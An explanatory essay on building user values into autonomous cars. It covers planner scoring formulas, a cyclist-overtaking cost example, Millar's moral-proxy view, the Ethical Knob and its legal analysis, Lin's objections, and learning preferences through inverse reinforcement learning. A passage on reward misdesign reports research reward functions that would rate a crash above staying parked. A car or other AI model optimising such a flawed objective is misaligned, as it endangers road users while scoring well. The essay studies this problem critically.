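# Building users' values into autonomous cars, and proving that the cars serve human wellbeing

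## What it means for a car to have its user's values

An autonomous car uses software to do some or all of the driving. Engineers grade cars' automation on six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5), and two kinds of car matter most for the debate about values. In a supervised system (Level 2), the software steers and brakes while a human watches the road and stays legally responsible. A driverless system (Level 4) needs no human to watch as long as the car stays within its approved conditions. Monash Lens' *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values* notes that most automated cars consumers can buy require a driver to monitor and override them. Driverless cars already carry passengers, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company's cars had driven well over 100 million miles on their own. A driver who dislikes what a supervised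 system is doing can brake, but a rider in a driverless car mostly has to accept the software's choices.

Value alignment means making a machine's behaviour fit human goals and values. For cars, the hard questions arise in mundane situations, and rare dilemmas are "a distraction" from these, according to a World Economic Forum article (2018). People tend to think first of one such dilemma, the tunnel problem, a thought experiment in which the car must either hit a child or kill its own passenger. The way a car picks a manoeuvre helps explain why the mundane situations are hard.

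### How a planner scores manoeuvres

Driving software repeats a cycle. It first senses the car's surroundings. Waymo's system, for instance, combines cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software then predicts what nearby people and vehicles will do next, generates candidate trajectories (paths with their timing), scores them, and chooses the best. The score comes from the objective, a numerical function that engineers also call a reward function when high is good or a cost function when low is good. The resulting rule, which maps what the car senses to what it does, is the policy.

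A recent research planner shows the scale of the thing. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, built one that generates 64 candidates at a time, each covering the next four seconds in half-second steps, and picks the one with the highest predicted score. The scoring rule belongs to NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded traffic, and *PlanWAM* (2026) sets it out in one line:

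score = no at-fault collision × on drivable road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

Every term runs from 0 to 1. The first two, which *DriveFuture* (2026) calls hard penalties, reduce the score to zero if a trajectory causes a crash or leaves the road, however fast it is. The other terms can offset one another. Progress has the same weight as keeping clear of imminent collisions, and comfort has two fifths the weight of either. People chose these weights, and they also chose to define comfort by the acceleration, jerk and turning of the car itself. The formula therefore doesn't count the fright a close pass gives a cyclist.

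### Overtaking a cyclist

A car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow two-way road. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) would add up penalties for risk, comfort and mobility for each trajectory, and choose the one with the lowest total. The paper defines risk as the probability of a collision times the harm it would do, with harm measured from 0 to 1. In the invented figures below, a harm of 1 stands for death, risk is in billionths, and one unit of discomfort is as bad as one lost second. The total penalty is therefore seconds lost, plus discomfort, plus *w* times the cyclist's risk, where *w* is a weight somebody has to pick.

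| Manoeuvre | Seconds lost | Discomfort | Cyclist's risk | Cost if *w* = 1 | Cost if *w* = 4 | Cost if *w* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past at once | 0 | 1 | 5 | **6** | 21 | 101 |
| Wait for a gap, pass wide | 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 | **14** | 30 |
| Stay behind until the road widens | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 20.8 | **24** |

The weight is the number of seconds of the passenger's time that the car will give up to spare the cyclist a one-in-a-billion chance of death. The road, the cyclist and the software's skill are the same in all three cost columns, but the car's behavior changes with the weight. It squeezes past the cyclist below a weight of 2.25, waits for a gap between 2.25 and 12.5, and stays behind above 12.5.

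Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest expressing everything in money, so that the terms add up without weights. Engineers then don't have to pick *w* directly, but the prices they use still contain a value judgement. The paper cites the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2020 as the value of a statistical life, which makes a billionth of a life worth 1.16 cents. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a second costs 0.56 cents, *w* is about 2.1, and the car squeezes past the cyclist. At $15 an hour, *w* is about 2.8 and the car waits for the gap. The car therefore gives the cyclist less room when its passenger's time is worth more.

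A designer can also use a limit instead of a weight. Geisslinger and colleagues set a maximum acceptable risk, and the car may exceed it only if no better trajectory exists. They illustrate this with a car behind cyclists, where overtaking is too risky and the car can stay behind. In the invented example, a limit of three billionths would rule out squeezing past, however much of a hurry the user was in. But the limit is also a number that has to be chosen, and they treat how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility as a question for society.

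The sum also depends on whose risk is included, and the table includes only the cyclist's. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated 683 traffic scenarios with a car that minimised its own risk (egoistic), the risk as other road users would see it (altruistic), or the average of both (collective). At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle arrived, while under the other two settings it stopped and let the vehicle through. Across the scenarios, moving from egoistic to collective raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and cut the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The altruistic setting produced the highest total risk because it put so much of it on the car. These percentages are rough because the simulated traffic did not react to the car, and the team set by hand how unsure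 other road users were about its next move.

Some cars have no such formula. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, explained in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that the company had moved to a single neural network that takes in camera video and outputs steering and acceleration. One reason was that "codifying human values is really difficult". For example, a car can brake early and gently or late and hard, and the right balance depends on speed and situation. His other example is a puddle that the car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. Drivers decide what to do at a glance, but few could write down how much risk of a head-on collision is acceptable to avoid a splash. Tesla's network learns such trade-offs from examples of driving. Nobody can look up *w*, because the weights are implicit in the network and the choice of training data.

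### Preferences, values and wellbeing

The cyclist example also helps distinguish preferences, values and wellbeing, terms that people use loosely. A preference is a person's ranking of options, as shown by her answers or choices. When the passenger is late for a meeting, she prefers that the car squeeze past the cyclist. A value is something she considers important on reflection, and when she isn't in a hurry, the same passenger may be quite sure that cyclists should get plenty of room. Her wellbeing is how well her life goes, whether judged by her feelings, her satisfaction or conditions such as health and safety.

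She is the end user, the person who owns, rides in or supervises the car. The cyclist is one of the other road users, who bear risk from the car but had no say in its settings, so *w* cannot be a matter of taste like seat heating. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) treats the distribution of driving risk as an ethical decision in itself, which should take account of how vulnerable road users are and whether they consented to the risk.

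### Where the question came from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, called for a change in his field's goal in *Of myths and moonshine* (November 2014). *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, summarises his proposal that researchers should stop aiming at pure intelligence and aim instead at intelligence provably aligned with human values, much as fusion researchers treat containment as part of their job.

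In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell called the phrase "deliberately provocative" because "provably" and "human values" seem not to belong together. He said values might always remain somewhat mysterious, but he hoped to prove that a machine could learn most of them from human behaviour, and that a machine with the basics right could not do much harm. His example of getting the basics wrong is a household robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and puts the cat in the oven. The robot has a good goal, feeding the family, but lacks knowledge so obvious that nobody thought to supply it. Russell expected a "values industry" to emerge to fill these gaps, because one such incident would be enough to put buyers off.

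Russell's slide deck *Provably Beneficial AI* states the aim more exactly. The robot's only objective is to realise human values, but it starts out uncertain what they are, and its best source of information is what people do. Russell listed as a desired theorem that the human is provably better off with the robot. He wanted to prove this first for an idealised problem, then move step by step towards reality.

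Russell's concern is how to convey the owner's values to the machine, but John C. Havens doubts that owners know their own values well enough to convey them. Havens directed an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. He opens *The Fleeting Opportunity to Create our Values by Design*, a June 2017 essay in the IEEE's *Technology and Society Magazine*, by telling readers to write down ten values they hold dear and can prove to themselves that they live by every day. He then asks, "How will machines know what we value if we don't know ourselves?" Havens (2017) proposes that people first identify, test and codify their own values.

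He also used "proof" in a more everyday sense. In *John C. Havens Interview* (Conn, 2017), an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said he would choose one car over another because he had been given proof that it did not harvest his physiological, facial and eye-tracking data. A certificate that a buyer can check is very different from a mathematical proof that the buyer will be better off.

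### Three claims in one

Someone who calls a car "aligned with its user's values" is making three claims, each of which can be true even if the next is false. The first is that the car does what its objective prescribes (implementation), the second is that the objective captures what the user values (elicitation), and the third is that acting on those values makes lives better (wellbeing).

Suppose the maker shipped the car with *w* = 1, and the owner is herself a weekend cyclist who would never knowingly pass that close. The car computes the three costs correctly, finds that 6 is the lowest and squeezes past. The implementation is correct, but elicitation has failed. A mathematical proof that the planner always picks the lowest-cost trajectory would still be valid, but it would prove that the car will make the close pass she hates.

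Published research contains much cruder cases. Knox and colleagues took nine reward functions from papers on training cars by trial and error, and used each to compare a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with leaving the car parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. They then calculated how often a car could crash before each function would rate driving as no better than staying parked. For all nine, that crash rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. These functions were designed for research, one of them for a racing game, and there is a practical reason to keep crash penalties low, since a car penalised heavily for crashing early in training may learn never to move. Still, a car that became better at optimising most of these functions would suit any user less.

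The NAVSIM score does better on the first comparison. On a clear road, a car that stands still loses all its progress points but no others and scores 7/12, or about 0.58, while a crash scores zero. The score does badly on the second comparison because NAVSIM averages over scenes. A planner that drives flawlessly in 59 percent of scenes and causes a crash in the other 41 percent would average 0.59 and rank above one that never moves. This hardly matters for comparing research planners, since nearly all of them avoid at-fault crashes in well over 95 percent of scenes, but it would matter a great deal if someone took the score for a statement of what people want. Safety standards do not offer a replacement for the score. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that two of the main ones, ISO 26262 and SOTIF, do not define safety in a way that designers could put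 into an objective.

Suppose elicitation succeeds. The owner thinks it over, concludes that punctuality matters more to her than a few billionths of risk to strangers, and picks *w* = 1 herself. The car now serves her values as she understands them. Each morning it saves her a few seconds behind each bicycle, but she rides tensed up for the next near miss. Her day goes no better than before, and the cyclists' days go worse. The third claim therefore fails even though the first two hold. Russell's desired theorem is about being better off, so it belongs to the third claim, whereas learning from behaviour bears on the second. The theorem follows only if satisfying the preferences people's behaviour reveals is good for them.

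There are four main views on how a car should get its values. The first is that users should set them, through a control that fixes how the car weighs their risk against other people's. The second is that the car should infer them from how people behave, using inverse reinforcement learning, a technique Russell favours. The third is that the public should choose one weighting for every car. The fourth, held by Havens, is that values should enter through the design process, with help from standards such as the IEEE's, and that the test is whether measures of wellbeing such as the OECD's Better Life Index go up.

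## The view that users should set the car's values themselves

Someone has to choose the weight *w* that sets how much room the car gives a cyclist. The philosopher Jason Millar thinks the end user should make such choices when the stakes are high enough. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), he notes that the press had debated at length how a driverless car should behave in an unavoidable crash but had said little about who should decide.

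### The car as a moral proxy

Millar starts his argument with the tunnel problem, which he devised. A car is carrying one passenger, Steve, along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child runs out and falls in the middle of the lane, too close for the car to stop. The car can go straight on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill Steve.

Millar thinks there is no correct answer for a designer to find. A very old passenger might always want the car to spare the child, while most people might prefer that it didn't swerve. He calls both choices reasonable, so a designer who programs one of them into every car is making an arbitrary choice for people who may die as a result.

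In medicine, a proxy is someone who decides for a patient. Millar extends the idea to machines, calling a device that settles a moral question a "moral proxy" for whoever set it. One of his examples is an implanted defibrillator, which shocks a failing heart back into rhythm. When the patient is dying of something else, leaving the device on or switching it off is a choice about how her life should end, and under medical ethics that choice is hers. Suppose Google's engineers had programmed Steve's car to protect him whenever he wasn't legally at fault. The car would then be Google's proxy, even though Steve might feel bound to risk his own life for a child. Millar calls this paternalism, even if Google happens to pick what Steve would have picked, because the company has still excluded him from a decision about his own life.

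His remedy is informed consent. Just as doctors explain chemotherapy or resuscitation and let the patient decide, designers should explain what the car's settings may lead to and let users choose. Users would have to choose before the trip. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, cites simulator experiments in which people who had been reading or napping needed up to 40 seconds to grasp the traffic situation again, but a typical accident allows only a second or two.

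Millar thinks designers should ask users only about choices serious enough to warrant it. Doctors don't ask for consent to everything, and a car that asked its user about every possible crash would be impractical to build, which would delay a technology that could reduce crashes overall. The philosopher Roger Crisp reports in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* that Millar would let buyers choose an "ethics package" but thinks it absurd to allow one that swerves only to avoid males.

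Crisp asks why, if there is no right answer, people's moral commitments should count only within a certain range. He finds it simpler to suppose that a right answer exists, that sexist answers are known to be wrong, and that nobody knows which of the remaining answers is right. Leaving the choice to individuals is a reasonable way to handle that ignorance. But ignorance can also be a reason for a fixed setting. Many people think it wrong to run the child over, and few think it wrong for a driver to give up her own life instead, so a driver who wants to minimise her chance of doing wrong should swerve. Crisp concludes that, other things being equal, designers should program cars to kill their users rather than an innocent person in the way. He is less sure about someone who steps out on purpose to make the car swerve. A reader replied that people admire the driver for choosing to swerve, and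 that few would approve of forcing the sacrifice on her.

A little evidence suggests that people disagree as much as Millar supposes. Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) reports a poll of just over 110 readers, of whom 64 percent wanted the car to go straight and 36 percent wanted it to swerve. About half of each group found the question easy. Asked who should decide, 44 percent chose the passenger, 33 percent lawmakers and 12 percent manufacturers or designers. The respondents volunteered and more than four fifths were men, so the figures don't reliably measure public opinion. Even in this small and rather uniform group, however, either fixed setting would have gone against the wishes of at least a third.

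The medical analogy is weakest where other people bear the risk. A patient who refuses resuscitation decides only about her own life, but Steve's setting also decides whether the child lives. Another reader of Crisp's post suggested a closer comparison: two patients need the same organ, and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Steve's consent can justify hitting the wall, because he is waiving his own protection, but not hitting the child, who agreed to nothing. Millar's argument works best for another of his examples, the animal lover who would rather hit the wall than a deer. If she is alone in the car and nobody is behind her, only she bears the risk, much like the patient.

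### The Ethical Knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagined a device that would let users choose their car's ethics setting, and asked how the law would treat it. The alternative is a mandatory ethics setting, the same for all cars, which some philosophers defend as better for everyone. Contissa and colleagues fear that many people would refuse to ride in cars with a compulsory impartial setting. If manufacturers chose the setting instead, they would be competing for passengers' money and would tend to put passengers' safety over pedestrians'.

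The simplest knob has three positions. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passenger to save others, in egoistic mode it always sacrifices others to save its passenger, and in impartial mode it minimises the number of deaths. The tunnel problem has one life on each side, so in impartial mode the car would break the tie by following a preset default or choosing at random. The user could change the setting from trip to trip, for instance when a child is on board.

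The legal argument depends on the defence of necessity. The details vary between countries, but the defence generally requires a present danger of serious bodily harm that the accused did not cause and could not otherwise avoid, and an act proportionate to that danger. In undated lecture slides on the knob, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor give the classic example of two climbers hanging from a fraying rope that won't hold both. The upper climber cuts the lower one loose.

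Like the upper climber, a human driver who hits a pedestrian because she would die if she swerved is saving her own life. Contissa and colleagues think she could plead necessity even if she killed several pedestrians. A programmer who wrote the same choice into the software was never in danger, and legal systems disagree on whether someone can plead necessity for killing one person to save another. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any jurisdiction would excuse a programmer for sacrificing several pedestrians to save one passenger. The knob gives the choice back to someone whose own life is at stake, so the defence may be available again. It would cover only criminal liability, so the passenger might still owe compensation, and insurers would presumably charge more for an egoistic setting.

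A passenger who sets the knob is in a slightly different position from a driver. Suppose the car is heading for several pedestrians and could swerve into a single passer-by, with no danger to anyone inside. A human driver who stays on course can say that she let people die but killed nobody. A user can't say this, because the car's behaviour was set in advance, whether it swerves or not. Contissa and colleagues conclude that in such a case the car must minimise deaths, whatever the knob's setting.

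But if choosing in advance removes that excuse, it may also remove the defense of necessity. The climber cuts the rope while it is fraying, whereas the user selects egoistic mode in her driveway, with no child in sight and no present danger. Contissa and colleagues reply, in effect, that the danger is present when the car acts and that the user foresaw it when she set the knob. A court might treat the same foresight as a reason to blame her. Contissa and colleagues cite no ruling on such a setting and leave regulators or courts to decide how much egoism the law should tolerate.

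### The arithmetic of a setting

The three-position knob works only if the car knows who will die. Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. The user gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets the remainder. Each manoeuvre then has an expected disutility:

disutility = weight of the endangered person's life × probability that the manoeuvre kills that person

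The car scores each manoeuvre by multiplying the weight of the person at risk by their chance of being killed, then picks the manoeuvre with the lower score. Suppose the user sets the passenger's weight at 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for a pedestrian. Swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk falls to 0.7, going straight scores 0.28 and the car goes straight. With equal weights, it would still swerve at that risk, because swerving would score 0.25 and going straight 0.35.

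The ratio of the two weights is easier to interpret than the weights themselves. At 0.6, the passenger counts 1.5 times as much as the pedestrian, so the car protects the passenger unless the pedestrian's risk is more than 1.5 times the passenger's. The pedestrian's risk is 1.8 times the passenger's in the first case and 1.4 times in the second. The table below applies the formula to those two cases and to two more extreme ones from the same paper. Each column heading gives the passenger's risk from swerving, then the pedestrian's risk from going straight.

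| Passenger's weight | Ratio to pedestrian's | 50% / 90% | 50% / 70% | 10% / 100% | 2% / 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | swerve | swerve | swerve | swerve |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | swerve | straight | swerve | swerve |
| 0.95 | 19 | straight | straight | straight | swerve |
| 0.99 | 99 | straight | straight | straight | straight |

In the bottom right cell, the car kills a pedestrian with certainty to spare its passenger a one-in-fifty risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that necessity would excuse a user who chose that setting. The dial is also very uneven. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the ratio by half, while moving it from 0.95 to 0.99 raises it fivefold.

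When several people are at risk, the car multiplies each disutility by the number of people. With four passengers, two pedestrians and the first set of figures, swerving scores 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 and going straight scores 0.36 × 2 = 0.72. The car therefore drives into the two pedestrians, although it would have swerved with one passenger and one pedestrian. The change comes from the number of passengers, not the user's egoism. An impartial car would also go straight, since swerving would cause 2 expected deaths and going straight 1.8.

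### Lin's objection

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, attacked adjustable settings in *Wired* in 2014, under a headline that called them "a terrible idea". Contissa and colleagues accept his point that a manufacturer who builds a knob with illegal settings is liable along with the user who selects one. The manufacturer therefore still has to decide which settings to allow, which means making the kind of moral choice for its customers that Millar wanted to take away from designers.

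Lin's 2016 chapter also explains why a choice made in advance is hard to excuse. A driver startled by an animal may swerve into oncoming traffic and kill a family, but prosecutors probably won't charge her, because she had only a split second to react and meant no harm. Programmers and manufacturers have plenty of time to think, so Lin holds them to a higher standard. He doesn't discuss users in that passage, but someone who sets the car's values at home also has time to think.

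Lin's other worry is about the people the car hits. Programming a car to prefer one kind of collision over another, he writes, "very much resembles a targeting algorithm". Suppose the car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. A car programmed to minimise harm would hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, and so penalise him for being careful. A car programmed to protect its occupants would hit whatever is lightest, which means a child before an adult and a motorcycle before a truck. Turning the knob towards egoism would therefore shift risk from the passenger mainly onto the people least able to survive a crash. Lin suggests that the owner may instead be obliged to absorb most of the harm, having brought the danger onto the road, at least when the alternative is hitting a pedestrian or a cyclist.

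Millar can reply that if users don't make the decision, somebody at the company will, and the buyer may never learn what it was. Lin agrees that there is no neutral option. In an interview with Bodnar (2019) in *A scientist's opinion*, he says that either the programmer and the company will decide, or a more inclusive group will, taking account of what the public wants. He calls the programming of cars a political decision that needs the public's support, though he adds that the public is clearly not always right. Neither philosopher would leave the decision to engineers, but they disagree on whether the passenger's stake entitles him to decide for everyone else involved. On a shared road, Lin's position is stronger. Millar's argument still holds where the risk falls on the user alone, as with the deer, and it still supports the demand that companies tell people what their cars will do.

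### Whether users can foresee what a setting will do

Consent is informed only if the person knows what she is agreeing to. A surgeon can tell a patient how many people survive an operation, but a user who sets the knob is choosing a number whose effects depend on crashes that nobody has described to her yet.

One of Lin's thought experiments shows how badly a sensible guess about the setting can go wrong. Your car is following a narrow road along a cliff when a school bus with 28 children comes round the bend, partly in your lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, which gives each of the 30 people involved a one-in-three chance of dying, or drive off the cliff and kill only you. Hitting the bus means ten expected deaths, so an impartial car drives off the cliff. Suppose you had set the knob at 0.9, giving your own life a weight of 0.9 and everyone else's a weight of 0.1. If the car adds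 up the weighted risks to everyone, the cliff scores 0.9. Hitting the bus scores 0.3 for you and about 0.97 for the other 29 people, about 1.27 in total. The car still drives you off the cliff, which few people who had turned a dial most of the way to "egoistic" would expect. It would hit the bus only if you valued your life more than 14.5 times as much as a stranger's.

The outcome also depends on how the car estimates risk from its sensor data. In the 0.6 example, the passenger lives or dies depending on whether the car estimates the pedestrian's risk at 90 or 70 percent. The user has no say in that estimate, which would be hard to get right in the last second before a crash. Two cars with the same setting but different prediction software could do opposite things, so choosing a weight doesn't guarantee the user the outcome she wants.

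Some moral views also don't match any setting of the knob. Contissa and colleagues discuss a proposal by the philosopher Derek Leben, inspired by John Rawls, that a car should make the worst-off person's position as good as possible. Suppose going straight gives one pedestrian a 0.9 chance of dying, and swerving gives each of three passers-by a 0.6 chance. A car that minimises expected deaths goes straight, because that leads to 0.9 expected deaths rather than 1.8. Leben's car swerves, because the worst-off person then faces a 0.6 chance of dying rather than 0.9. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Someone who didn't know which of the four people she was would face a 0.45 chance of dying if the car swerved and 0.225 if it went straight. They may be right, but a user who sided with Leben couldn't get the car she wanted at any setting, because the knob only changes how much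 each life counts, and the software already fixes how the lives are added up.

The knob also weighs lives only against other lives. A setting of 0.6 doesn't determine how many seconds of the passenger's time the car should give up to slightly reduce the risk to the cyclist in the earlier example. Everyday settings might be easier to understand. A reader of Crisp's post imagined that manufacturers find they can prevent almost all collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by driving at 80 percent of the speed limit, which makes journeys 25 percent longer. Should owners be able to override the slower speed? Users could easily understand that choice, much as Tesla drivers already pick a speed profile. However, the clearer such a setting is, the more obvious it is that it lets one person save time by putting another at greater risk.

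### Letting the car find the setting

If users can't work out the right knob setting for every crash, the car might work it out for them. In *A genetic approach to the Ethical Knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) simulated cars that learn the setting from collisions, aiming to balance passengers' ethical preferences against social values. The team included two of the knob's inventors, Lagioia and Sartor.

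Each simulated car is a neural network that takes in a crash scenario and produces a knob level. Starting with random networks, a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, scores them, keeps the fittest and combines them to produce the next generation. The score depends partly on what other cars do, according to cartabinaria's *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, students' notes on a lecture by team member Andrea Loreggia. A car receives a reward for swerving when the average car would go straight, and a penalty for going straight when the average car would swerve. In notes on the same material, La Forgia records that the team compared the number of victims with the numbers for three reference cars, one that minimised victims, one that maximised them and one that always took the optimal action. The team concluded that suitable sanctions and rewards can make the cars converge on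 socially valuable behaviour.

The slides by Contissa and colleagues describe a related simulation, with preliminary results. A thousand cars went through a thousand accident scenarios in each of a thousand generations, and adjusted their knobs with experience. The population quickly became egoistic when the penalty for selfish choices was small, and became altruistic when it was large. Since the cars were built to maximise a payoff from which the programmers subtracted that penalty, this is roughly what one would expect, and the results are little evidence of how real owners would behave.

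The simulation raises a problem for inferring a user's values from her knob setting. Its costs stand for things like fines and insurance premiums as well as moral discomfort. If owners respond to these costs, a driver may choose the altruistic setting because it is cheaper, and a car that follows it faithfully will be acting on her budget rather than her values.

The 2020 design also changes what the knob's position represents. In the original version, it was the passenger's own statement of how much her life should count. In the lecture notes, it is the car's assessment of how much each life should count, based on several inputs, including the passenger's attitude, the number of pedestrians, and how badly each person might be hurt. The designers write the scoring rule that sets how much her attitude counts, so they regain much of the authority that Millar wanted to give to users.

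## The view that the car should learn values from behaviour

The Ethical Knob works only if somebody can say in advance how much each thing should count. A later Quanta Magazine article reports Russell's argument that no designer can list and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat in a reward function, or even know what the right ones are. In the same article, Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, applies this to cars. She says people asked what they want from an autonomous car answer "collision avoidance", but a car built for that alone drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. In San Francisco, she has often ended up behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind.

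Russell proposes a machine that starts out unsure of its objective and learns it from what people do. He first wrote that the machine should realise human "values", but changed the word to "preferences" in later slides. The change makes the proposal less ambitious, because a person's behaviour shows fairly directly how she ranks her options but only indirectly what she considers important on reflection.

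A machine this uncertain can still be useful. In Russell's example, a robot is told to "fetch some coffee" and has almost no other information about what its owner wants. It can treat the instruction as evidence that she values coffee more than it had estimated, and leave everything else as it is, because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly to their liking. Similarly, a car could treat "I'm late" as evidence that its passenger values time more than usual this morning, without disregarding cyclists' safety. Russell also argues that this uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

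### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, software receives an objective and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with a record of what someone did and looks for the objective that person seems to have been pursuing. Russell developed it from 1998 onwards, partly with the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

In the cyclist example, suppose a driver waits for a gap and then passes wide. If she was minimising the total penalty, her weight *w* must lie between 2.25 and 12.5, the range in which that manoeuvre has the lowest penalty. Watching her on other roads would narrow the range, though several objectives may still fit everything she does.

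*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using this method unmodified. First, a robot that watches people get their morning coffee and adopts their objective will try to get coffee for itself. Rewarding the robot when the human gets what she wants fixes this. The second flaw is harder to fix. The method assumes that the person does her task as efficiently as possible, but someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where she keeps the spare beans.

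Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world, and each sees the state of that world and what the other does. Only the human knows θ, the number or set of numbers that fixes her reward function. The robot has a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. At every step both players receive the human's actual reward, and both try to maximise its expected total, with later rewards discounted. The human teaches and the robot learns, though the rules don't require it, because a robot that understands θ gets a higher reward for both of them.

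In one example, which does not involve cars, a person and a robot make office supplies. To her a paperclip is worth θ dollars and a staple 1 − θ dollars. Russell sets θ at 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth $1.02, rather than one of each, worth $1.00. But a robot that took the two staples as an ordinary demonstration would conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth $45.90, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth $50, for a total of $51.00. She therefore does better by giving up two cents on her own turn to show the robot that she values the two items almost equally.

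Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that behaving like an expert is not always the best way to teach a robot that expects expert behaviour. They also ran simulations on a grid with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The simulated human either headed straight for the most rewarding spot or took a route that showed the robot several rewarding areas. The second approach gave the robot a better estimate on every measure. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed that the human was fairly reliable but not perfect, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between objectives that lead to the same best route.

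Similarly, a driver who knows the software is learning from her might give a cyclist far more room than usual to teach it to leave space. Software that treated this as her normal driving would overestimate how much time she is willing to lose.

The optimal strategies in the game are hard to compute, and they assume that the two players can agree on a plan beforehand, which the team calls clearly infeasible in reality. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor and removes the assumption that the human is rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the human still teaches and the robot still interprets her actions as teaching. These results come from simulated people, so they don't show how well real drivers would play the human's role.

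### Learning from comparisons

People can't always demonstrate what they want. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) give the example of an aggressive driving manoeuvre, which many people would struggle to perform. Few could say what numerical reward it deserves, either. The researchers instead show a person two trajectories and ask which she prefers.

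Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out the mathematics. The software describes each trajectory by a list of features, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a reward. The weights are what it has to find. Since people hesitate and make mistakes, it doesn't assume that they always choose the trajectory with the higher reward. It uses this formula instead:

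probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Two equally good trajectories each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and the larger the difference in quality, the more predictable the answer. After each answer, the software uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate set of weights. It multiplies that probability by the chance that someone with those weights would have answered that way, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

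The overtaking example can show one such update. Suppose the software considers only three values of *w* (1, 4 and 20) and initially treats them as equally likely. Reward is the negative of cost. Dividing the costs by 5 allows for a realistic amount of human error, so that a person choosing between two options whose costs differ by 5 units picks the lower-cost one 73 percent of the time.

The software first asks whether she would rather squeeze past the cyclist or wait and pass wide. If her weight is 1, squeezing past scores 5 units better, and she would choose the wide pass 27 percent of the time. If it is 4, the wide pass scores 7 units better, and she would choose it 80 percent of the time. If it is 20, she would almost always choose it. She chooses the wide pass. Multiplying each weight's starting probability of one third by 0.27, 0.80 and 1.00 gives 0.09, 0.27 and 0.33, which rescale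 to 13 percent for a weight of 1, 39 percent for 4 and 48 percent for 20.

| Weight *w* | At the start | Chance of choosing "wide" over "squeeze" | After that answer | Chance of choosing "wide" over "stay behind" | After both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 27% | 13% | 86% | 21% |
| 4 | 33% | 80% | 39% | 80% | 58% |
| 20 | 33% | 100% | 48% | 23% | 21% |

Bıyık and Sadigh choose the next question so that it is sure to rule out many of the possible weights, whichever way the person answers. With two possible answers, this is the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Repeating the first question would reveal little, because the software now estimates an 83 percent chance that she would choose the wide pass. Given a choice between squeezing past and staying behind, it predicts a 69 percent chance that she would stay behind. Between passing wide and staying behind, it predicts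 a 53 to 47 split, so it asks her that. She picks the wide pass again, and a weight of 4 becomes the most likely, at 58 percent.

Two identical trajectories would satisfy the rule with a perfect 50–50 split, but the answer would be worthless. The simplified formula that Bıyık and Sadigh use to speed up the computation avoids this problem. Under it, an answer counts only against weights that favour the other option, so a choice between identical trajectories rules out no weights.

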